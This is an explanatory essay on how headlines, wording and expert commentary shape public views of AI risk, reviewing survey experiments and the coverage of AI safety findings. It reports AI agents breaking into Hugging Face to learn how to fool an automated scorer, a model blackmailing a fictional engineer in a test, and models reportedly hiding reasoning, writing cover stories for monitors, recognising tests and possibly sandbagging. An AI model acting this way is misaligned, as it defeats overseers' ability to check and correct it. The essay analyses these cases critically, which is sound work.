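The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

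The exception is in the last row. As the critics had predicted, people in the second study who had read about catastrophe expected present harms to have a smaller impact. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 registered hypotheses, the *P* value (the chance of seeing so large a difference if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The third study was larger and found no drop.

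This is fairly good evidence against a large distraction effect. In the results section, the researchers report no *consistent* evidence of distraction, but in the title and discussion they say without qualification that warnings of catastrophe do not distract from present harms. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, also leaves out the borderline result. The omission is small, but anyone who read only the release would think the results had all pointed the same way.

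The experiments also measured only what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that talk of catastrophe could affect funding and regulators' priorities without changing anyone's survey answers.

### Human-like wording

Journalists and researchers often write that a model "thinks", "decides" or "wants" something. Such *anthropomorphic* language attributes human traits to something that isn't human. Critics worry that it leads readers to overestimate what AI can do, or to blame the machine instead of the company that built it.

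Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording changes what people think of AI. They made two versions of published explanatory articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers replaced verbs like "think" and also rewrote sentences to describe people using the system as a tool instead of the system acting by itself.

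The researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science, randomly assigned each person one set of articles, and asked for their views before and after reading. Each set was seven or eight pages long. The researchers asked who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. They excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people.

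The researchers analysed the answers with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = P(data if the wording matters) ÷ P(data if it doesn't).

Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten throws, and you want to know whether it is fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time. A fair coin gives exactly eight heads about 4.4% of the time, and the weighted coin about 30% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities, called the Bayes factor, is 30 ÷ 4.4, or about 7, in favour of the weighted coin. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and one between one third and 3 is inconclusive. A Bayes factor can also provide evidence for "no difference", whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find evidence of a difference.

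When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For AI's overall effect on society, the data were about eight times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. After the language-model articles, people's view of that effect improved by an average of 0.13 points on a five-point scale, with or without the human-like wording. The wording didn't noticeably change whom people blamed for harm either.

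The researchers' conclusion depends partly on how large an effect they expected. They assumed a real effect would typically be around an eighth of the answer scale. When they halved that figure, only two of the 13 measures for language models still gave moderate evidence of no difference. The study is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could matter if millions of people read such language every day.

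### A text about AI's dangers

Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people a set of articles about the dangers of AI, to check that reading could change anyone's views in one session. The set contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's June 2025 study of blackmail by AI models.

Afterwards, the average rating of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points lower, and confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 and 37. The first is very strong evidence that the text changed the ratings, but the change of 0.40 points was only a tenth of the scale's range.

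The articles about danger probably lowered this group's confidence, although the researchers compared the group only with its own earlier answers and asked different questions about safety testing before and after. The second set of questions might have drawn lower scores whatever people had read, but the four groups with neutral articles answered the same two sets, and their scores rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points.

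The same comparison suggests that the researchers missed an effect. Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points after the danger text, a change the researchers counted as inconclusive. It fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points after the neutral texts, probably because the second set of statements was more extreme, including one that humans might no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. People who had read about the dangers therefore ended up more worried about losing control than the other groups did.

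### Workplace robots and campaign messages

*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) found clearer effects of framing. The researchers showed each of 1,150 people in Germany one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work alongside factory staff. Each article was positive or negative, and dealt with accidents, job security or workers' autonomy. All six had a headline, three to five sentences and the same picture.

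The articles changed how people rated the robots' risks, benefits and overall value, and how they weighed the risks against the benefits. After a positive article, perceived risks and benefits counted separately towards a person's overall rating. After a negative article, the benefits counted for less among people who saw high risks. The estimates imply that, for someone whose perception of risk was one standard deviation above average, the benefits had about half their usual influence. A reader who is already alarmed may therefore give little credit to a benefit mentioned later in the story.

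However, the positive and negative articles contained different news. One positive headline said that assembly robots reduce the risk of accidents, and its negative counterpart was about a loss of safety. This is not *framing* in the narrow sense of presenting the same facts differently. The result shows that people respond to good and bad news about robots, but not that they respond to wording.

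Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also compared messages with different content. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, as a measure of what might move them to sign a petition or contact a representative.

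Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. The theme mattered more than how the researchers presented it. But this method only ranks the messages against each other. It doesn't measure how persuasive each one is, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later signed anything. Even the lowest-ranked message may persuade people, so the result is compatible with the findings that warnings of catastrophe change opinions. A person may become more worried about extinction and still think that a message about children is a better reason to write to a politician.

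Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI. This goal affects their advice, though it doesn't invalidate their ranking. They note that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, and recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". This may be useful to a campaigner, but someone trying to inform the public accurately about a risk would need to say how common the harm is.

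### What nobody has tested

In these experiments, giving people different information about AI clearly changed their opinions, but when Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, opinions hardly moved. Writers who want to inform people should therefore probably worry less about whether to say a model "decided" to do something and more about including the conditions in which it did it.

Wording is harder to separate from content in a headline. Hou and colleagues edited articles several pages long, where correct explanation surrounded a misleading verb. A headline lacks that context, and changing one verb can change the claim, as when Entrepreneur turned the blackmail result into a forecast. The experiment on human-like wording does not show that such changes are harmless.

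None of these researchers compared the same real safety finding with and without its context. The experiment with the danger articles came close, because the articles included Anthropic's blackmail study and the researchers tested whether readers knew that the experiments were artificial simulations. But everyone in that group read the same version. The experiments on caveats in other kinds of news suggest that context would make readers more cautious, but they don't show how much it would change readers' view of an AI system.

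The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could tell one group that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84% of test runs. A second group would also learn that the engineer was fictional and that the model had only two options. A third would get all of this, plus an explanation that the figure doesn't measure how often blackmail happens in ordinary use. Each group would then estimate how many ordinary conversations out of a million involve blackmail, and say whether they would give the model access to their email. Researchers could repeat the questions a week later.

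The questions should test whether people understood the finding as well as how worried they are. Most existing studies measure concern or approval, but a rise in concern can be either mistaken or warranted. Someone who had never heard that AI models can misbehave in tests perhaps should be more worried after reading about it.

All the experiments on AI also share some practical limits. Participants answered straight after reading, so nobody knows how long the changes last. Most of the studies recruited from online panels, whose members are used to surveys, and Hou and colleagues' participants were younger than the general public. Researchers paid participants to read attentively, whereas someone glancing at headlines on a phone may take in less but may also see twenty similar ones in a month. People who change their answer on a scale may not change their decisions. Hoes and Gilardi asked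 some participants to sign a petition, but the results they highlight are about perceptions of risk.

### Three headlines for Claude Mythos Preview

A true headline can still give a false impression, as could happen with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. In the introduction to the model's system card, Anthropic judged the model to be its best-aligned so far. The company reportedly also considered it a higher risk than earlier models, although the exact wording of that judgement is less certain.

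These two statements sound contradictory, but they measure different things. Alignment concerns how often a model does something its developer or user didn't intend. Risk also depends on how much damage the model can do and how many tasks people give it:

expected damage = number of tasks × chance of a harmful action per task × average damage per harmful action.

Suppose an older model carries out a million tasks, acts harmfully once in 10,000, and causes $1,000 of damage each time. That makes 100 harmful actions and $100,000 of damage. A newer model acts harmfully only once in 40,000 tasks, but it is more capable and causes $10,000 of damage each time. Over the same million tasks, it causes 25 harmful actions and $250,000 of damage. The newer model misbehaves a quarter as often and is still two and a half times as risky. (All these numbers are invented.)

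Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so its mistakes could plausibly do more damage than an earlier model's. Good behaviour can also lead people to trust a model with more tasks, more access and less supervision.

Someone who had to choose a headline could write any of these:

| Headline | What a reader would infer |
|---|---|
| **Alarming:** Anthropic Admits New AI Is Riskier Than Its Earlier Models | The model behaves worse than earlier ones, and the company has been forced to confess it |
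| **Reassuring:** Anthropic's New AI Is Its Best Behaved Yet | The model is safer than earlier ones, so people can trust it with more |
| **Accurate:** Anthropic's New AI Misbehaves Less in Tests but Could Do More Damage | Harmful actions are less likely, but each one could be more serious |

The first two headlines would both be defensible summaries of something Anthropic had concluded, but people who saw only one would disagree with people who saw only the other about whether AI was becoming safer. In the alarming headline, "admits" suggests guilt. The evidence on human-like wording gives some reason to think that replacing "admits" with "says" would help only a little, because the larger problem is that the headline leaves out half of the finding.

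The accurate headline is only a few words longer. The words "in tests" identify the source of the evidence, which matters because the model reportedly showed signs of recognising some of its tests. If it behaved better for that reason, harmful actions could be more likely in real use than Anthropic measured. The signs of test recognition don't fit in the headline and belong in the first paragraph, along with Anthropic's estimate of the overall risk. A model can be riskier than its predecessors and still pose a very small risk, and readers can't tell from any of the three headlines whether this one does.

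## What expert commentary adds and changes

Many people will rely on experts to tell them whether Claude Mythos Preview is safer than older models, because few will read the system card themselves. How much an expert can add depends on what they have seen. Some have read only the published report, others have examined the data behind it, and others describe work inside a company, which readers cannot check.

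### Reading the published report closely

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test their models for dangerous capabilities and then call them safe enough, usually without explaining how the results support that conclusion. The problem is worst for biological and cyber threats, where the models' scores often look high. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought a model with those scores was still below its danger threshold.

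Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. If testers give a model poor tools or too few attempts, its score will be too low. He thinks the companies underestimate their models this way and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

One reader suggested the blackmail test as another example, since Anthropic had described it only briefly. Stein-Perlman replied that his post covered capability tests because the companies based their safety claims on those, and that Anthropic did not base its claim on the alignment tests. He also wasn't sure what further details about the blackmail would have helped. The blackmail rates for earlier models would have been useful. If he is right that Anthropic's claim didn't depend on the alignment tests, many of the headlines in May 2025 were about a result that mattered little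 to Anthropic's case for releasing the model.

An argument like Stein-Perlman's is easy to check, because anyone can read the same reports. It can show that a company has not supported its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false, since the company may have good reasons it didn't publish.

In May 2026, a chart by METR was causing alarm about Mythos. The chart shows the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete half the time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, used published results to calm people down. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he replied that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody had data for 95% or 99%. He thought much of the recent improvement came from tools added to the models, such as programs that run and check code. He also pointed out that Mythos was not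 far off the earlier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

Arithmetic supports his point about the bar. If a job consists of four such tasks and each independently succeeds half the time, the whole job succeeds 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6%. At 99% per task, it would succeed 96% of the time. A company that wants to replace a worker should care about this difference. A 50% success rate is less reassuring for dangerous tasks, because a criminal who can break into half of his targets can still do a lot of harm.

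The claim about the trend is harder to settle. According to a passage in writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter, Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in only 2.2 months on Anthropic's own version of the index. A commenter replied that both readings used the same data points from Anthropic. Someone who saw only Marcus's post would not know that other careful readers disagreed.

### What METR saw at OpenAI

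METR's researchers had much more evidence when they investigated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

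The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In the common account, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated in July, they broke in to steal the solutions. The agents hardly needed the solutions, because within hours of starting to communicate they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and would fail them for cheating.

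The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

Both accounts can fairly be summarized as "cheating on a test", but they suggest different remedies. An engineer who believed the agents were stealing solutions would restrict access to the answers. METR's account draws attention to the tasks instead. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the required method, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. METR also describes agents working hard to deceive whatever was grading them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood Research, added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

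OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | From before the attack to the days after it | Almost entirely July 7–13 |
| Main subject | How the breach happened and why safeguards failed | What the agents did, how they cooperated and why |
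| Notable finding | OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened | The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer |
| Missing | The exact prompt and the agents' real messages | How training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work |

Each report includes details that the other leaves out. For example, METR described instructions that OpenAI omitted, which told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. But the reports don't independently confirm the same events, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew partly on METR's work, and METR got its data from OpenAI.

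METR's insight into the data was also limited. The transcripts were too long for its three investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether they thought anything important was missing. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had "impacted judgment calls" during editing.

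Few evaluators are this open about their position. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR's openness gave its critics plenty of material. When *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that nobody should call the report independent, while another was glad to have more than OpenAI's own account.

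Both have a point. The finding about the scorer seems fairly reliable because it is based on what the agents wrote to each other and isn't favorable to OpenAI. The restrictions matter more for the questions that METR agreed not to ask.

### Unnamed staff in November

Some commentary comes from people who know more than any investigator but can't show readers what they know. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be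 fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

A reader can't evaluate "difficult, if not impossible" without knowing which model was tested, what the test involved and how often containment failed. Two dozen people are also a small sample of companies that employ thousands, and probably an unrepresentative one, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills wrote that "some" held one view and "others" the second, so readers can't tell how many held each.

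Executives have said similar things publicly, which makes the account more believable. In August, Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Neither statement confirms the details about hidden reasoning.

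The coverage quickly lost the disagreement among the sources. The headline on Mills's own story called the models "too powerful to ever release", although some of her sources thought the problem could be fixed. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that some insiders wanted training to stop, but it left out those who were more hopeful. It also quoted a commentator who wrote that "the cognitive nuclear bomb is nigh".

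Representative Greg Casar responded more usefully, saying the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. If they testified, members of Congress could ask for the names of the tests and the number of failures, and could ask the same questions of staff who disagreed. An employee who fears losing their job may be unable to testify without legal protection.

### Agreement, disagreement and false balance

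People who can't judge a technical argument often ask what experts in general think. Researchers have tested how much the answer influences them, mostly on topics where scientists largely agree.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments in which researchers told people about scientific agreement on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines. People's estimates of how much scientists agree rose by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts rose by only 0.12. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among more than 10,000 people. Those who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change corrected their estimates of the consensus and became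 slightly more convinced and more worried. Their support for public action did not clearly change.

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) reported a survey experiment in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for a policy.

News stories can create an impression of disagreement by giving each side equal space. For *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read different articles. Some articles gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, some gave only one side, and some were about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided.

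Koehler (2016) found that stating how many experts are on each side is not enough to show people how much the experts agree. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, he gave everyone the full count of a panel's opinions, and some people also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts than those who had only the count, and were worse at telling lopsided issues from divided ones.

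AI risk differs from these subjects because experts are divided. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but some gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A television debate between someone who expects catastrophe and someone who dismisses it would not show viewers this range of estimates, and a journalist could not honestly write that "experts agree" on the size of the risk.

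Experts agree more on narrower points. For instance, hardly anyone who has studied the blackmail test thinks that 84% is the rate of blackmail in ordinary use. Commentators can state such agreement clearly even when they disagree about how worrying the result is.

### An evening at Harvard

A small study from March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), shows how one expert's argument may affect people who know different amounts about AI. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why he thinks sufficiently advanced AI would threaten human survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

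About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up a single range, from the one around 50% to the one around 70%. The mean rose by about six points, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

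Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to move up or down, the chance of each result would be:

- nine newcomers all moving up: (1/2)⁹ = 1/512, or about 0.2%
- two experts both moving down: (1/2)² = 1/4, or 25%.

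The rise among newcomers is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but the fall among experts could easily be chance, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for it weak. They suggest the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. A simpler explanation for the eight experts whose views did not change at all is that they had heard the arguments before.

The study had no control group, such as people who took the same surveys before and after a talk on another subject, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice or sitting among people who seemed convinced. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the answers, that the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and that other speakers might produce different results. Soares also had a stake in the outcome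 because he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They had just spent an hour with an expert whose views are far from typical in his field. The audience's median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, though the researchers had answered without the condition that development would be unimpeded. The study shows that a single evening changed the newcomers' estimates, but not whether the new estimates were more accurate.

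### Why experts and the public react differently

Someone new to AI reacts mainly to what a model did. An expert also asks how researchers produced the result, whether older models did the same, and what the report leaves out. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

The Hugging Face breach shows why asking these questions can make an expert both calmer and more worried. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, which is 3.5% even if there were only 20,000 agents. But most agents never found the message board where the others were communicating. Of the 533 that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Most agents therefore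 seem to have caused no trouble of this kind, but the high rate among board users suggests that this was mostly because the rest never met the group.

Experts are usually less alarmed when a test's method explains much of its result. Several commenters on LessWrong blamed ExploitGym's impossible tasks for much of the agents' behaviour, just as critics of the blackmail test called its scenario contrived. Some experts doubt the whole line of research. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who wrote that most papers on scheming "skip basic scientific rigor". A comparison with older models can also reassure experts if it shows that a supposedly new behaviour is an old one.

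Experts become more worried when a reassuring result comes from a test that could easily have missed the problem. Redwood Research's *SOTA alignment assessments don't strongly* argues that developers' alignment assessments are less reliable than their system cards suggest. Models probably recognise many of the tests, and they could deliberately do badly on tests of their ability to act covertly. A pass will probably reassure the public, but an expert may ask whether the model knew it was being tested.

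Seeing the data can also increase an expert's concern. One of the Hugging Face investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Experts also notice where a caveat was left out. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised METR's technical report on an earlier version of its chart for carefully describing its limits, but complained that METR's blog and tweets didn't mention them. Only the minority who read the long version, such as Nathan Lambert, are likely to notice the omission.

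Experts can still be unreliable as a group. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that specialists widely accepted METR's graph despite its unrealistic tasks and small, biased human comparison group. The graph fitted what many of them already believed about rapid progress. People also tend to go into AI safety because they are worried about AI, and into building AI products because they are hopeful about it, so each group's reaction partly reflects who joined it.

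### Whether the warnings are self-serving

When a developer warns about AI risk, readers often ask what the company gains from it. The Associated Press examined this question in September 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. Both companies were preparing to go public. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that they had to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous.

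The critics made several different accusations. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the warnings were meant to win over investors and to shut out smaller competitors by making the largest companies look like the safest choice. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction diverts attention from present dangers such as military uses of AI. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency and wanted to choose their own evaluators. (He now works for an evaluation group, so he has an interest in the subject too.)

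Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, has nearly the opposite complaint from Rolfes. He thinks the danger is real and that the companies' talk weakens the political will to address it. Both men distrust the warnings, but only Kokotajlo's criticism gives readers more reason to worry about AI.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

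These replies are relevant because a sincere company and a calculating one would not be equally likely to do what they describe. Suppose that a reader thinks the two kinds of company are equally common, and that nine in ten of each would publish a warning if it were free to do so. The warning then tells the reader nothing. Suppose that half of the sincere companies would also accept an expensive pause, but only one in ten of the calculating ones would. After a pause, the odds of sincerity are

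0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 to 1, or about 83%.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones are disputable. A pause can also prevent an expensive accident or attract publicity, so a calculating company might accept one more often than in this example. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who said the Hugging Face incident had caused real concern among researchers. If so, OpenAI's caution that summer was at least partly sincere, though it could also have had commercial reasons.

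A company's warnings are more credible if it made them before they were profitable, which anyone can check in Anthropic's case from the dates. They are also more credible if its internal documents match its public statements, if it publishes results that make it look worse than its rivals, and if it supports binding rules and inspectors it did not choose. Such evidence would help more than another essay by a chief executive. Stosz's criticism is the most damaging here because the companies could answer it at any time by asking for government testing.

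Several of the staff who spoke to Mills complained that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and feared they would put profit first. If the companies were inventing a danger to impress investors, their own employees would be more likely to accuse them of exaggerating it. The complaints suggest that people inside the companies are sincerely worried, though they could be mistaken.

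A company's motive for publishing a finding doesn't settle whether the finding is true. *Against credulous AI hype* treats model reports as advertising aimed at customers and investors, but concedes that this doesn't make everything in them false. Motive matters most when nobody else can check a claim and when a company has chosen which of its results to publish. It matters much less once outsiders have their own evidence. For example, OpenAI may have had something to gain by describing how dangerous its agents were, but Hugging Face had already found and announced the break-in on its own.
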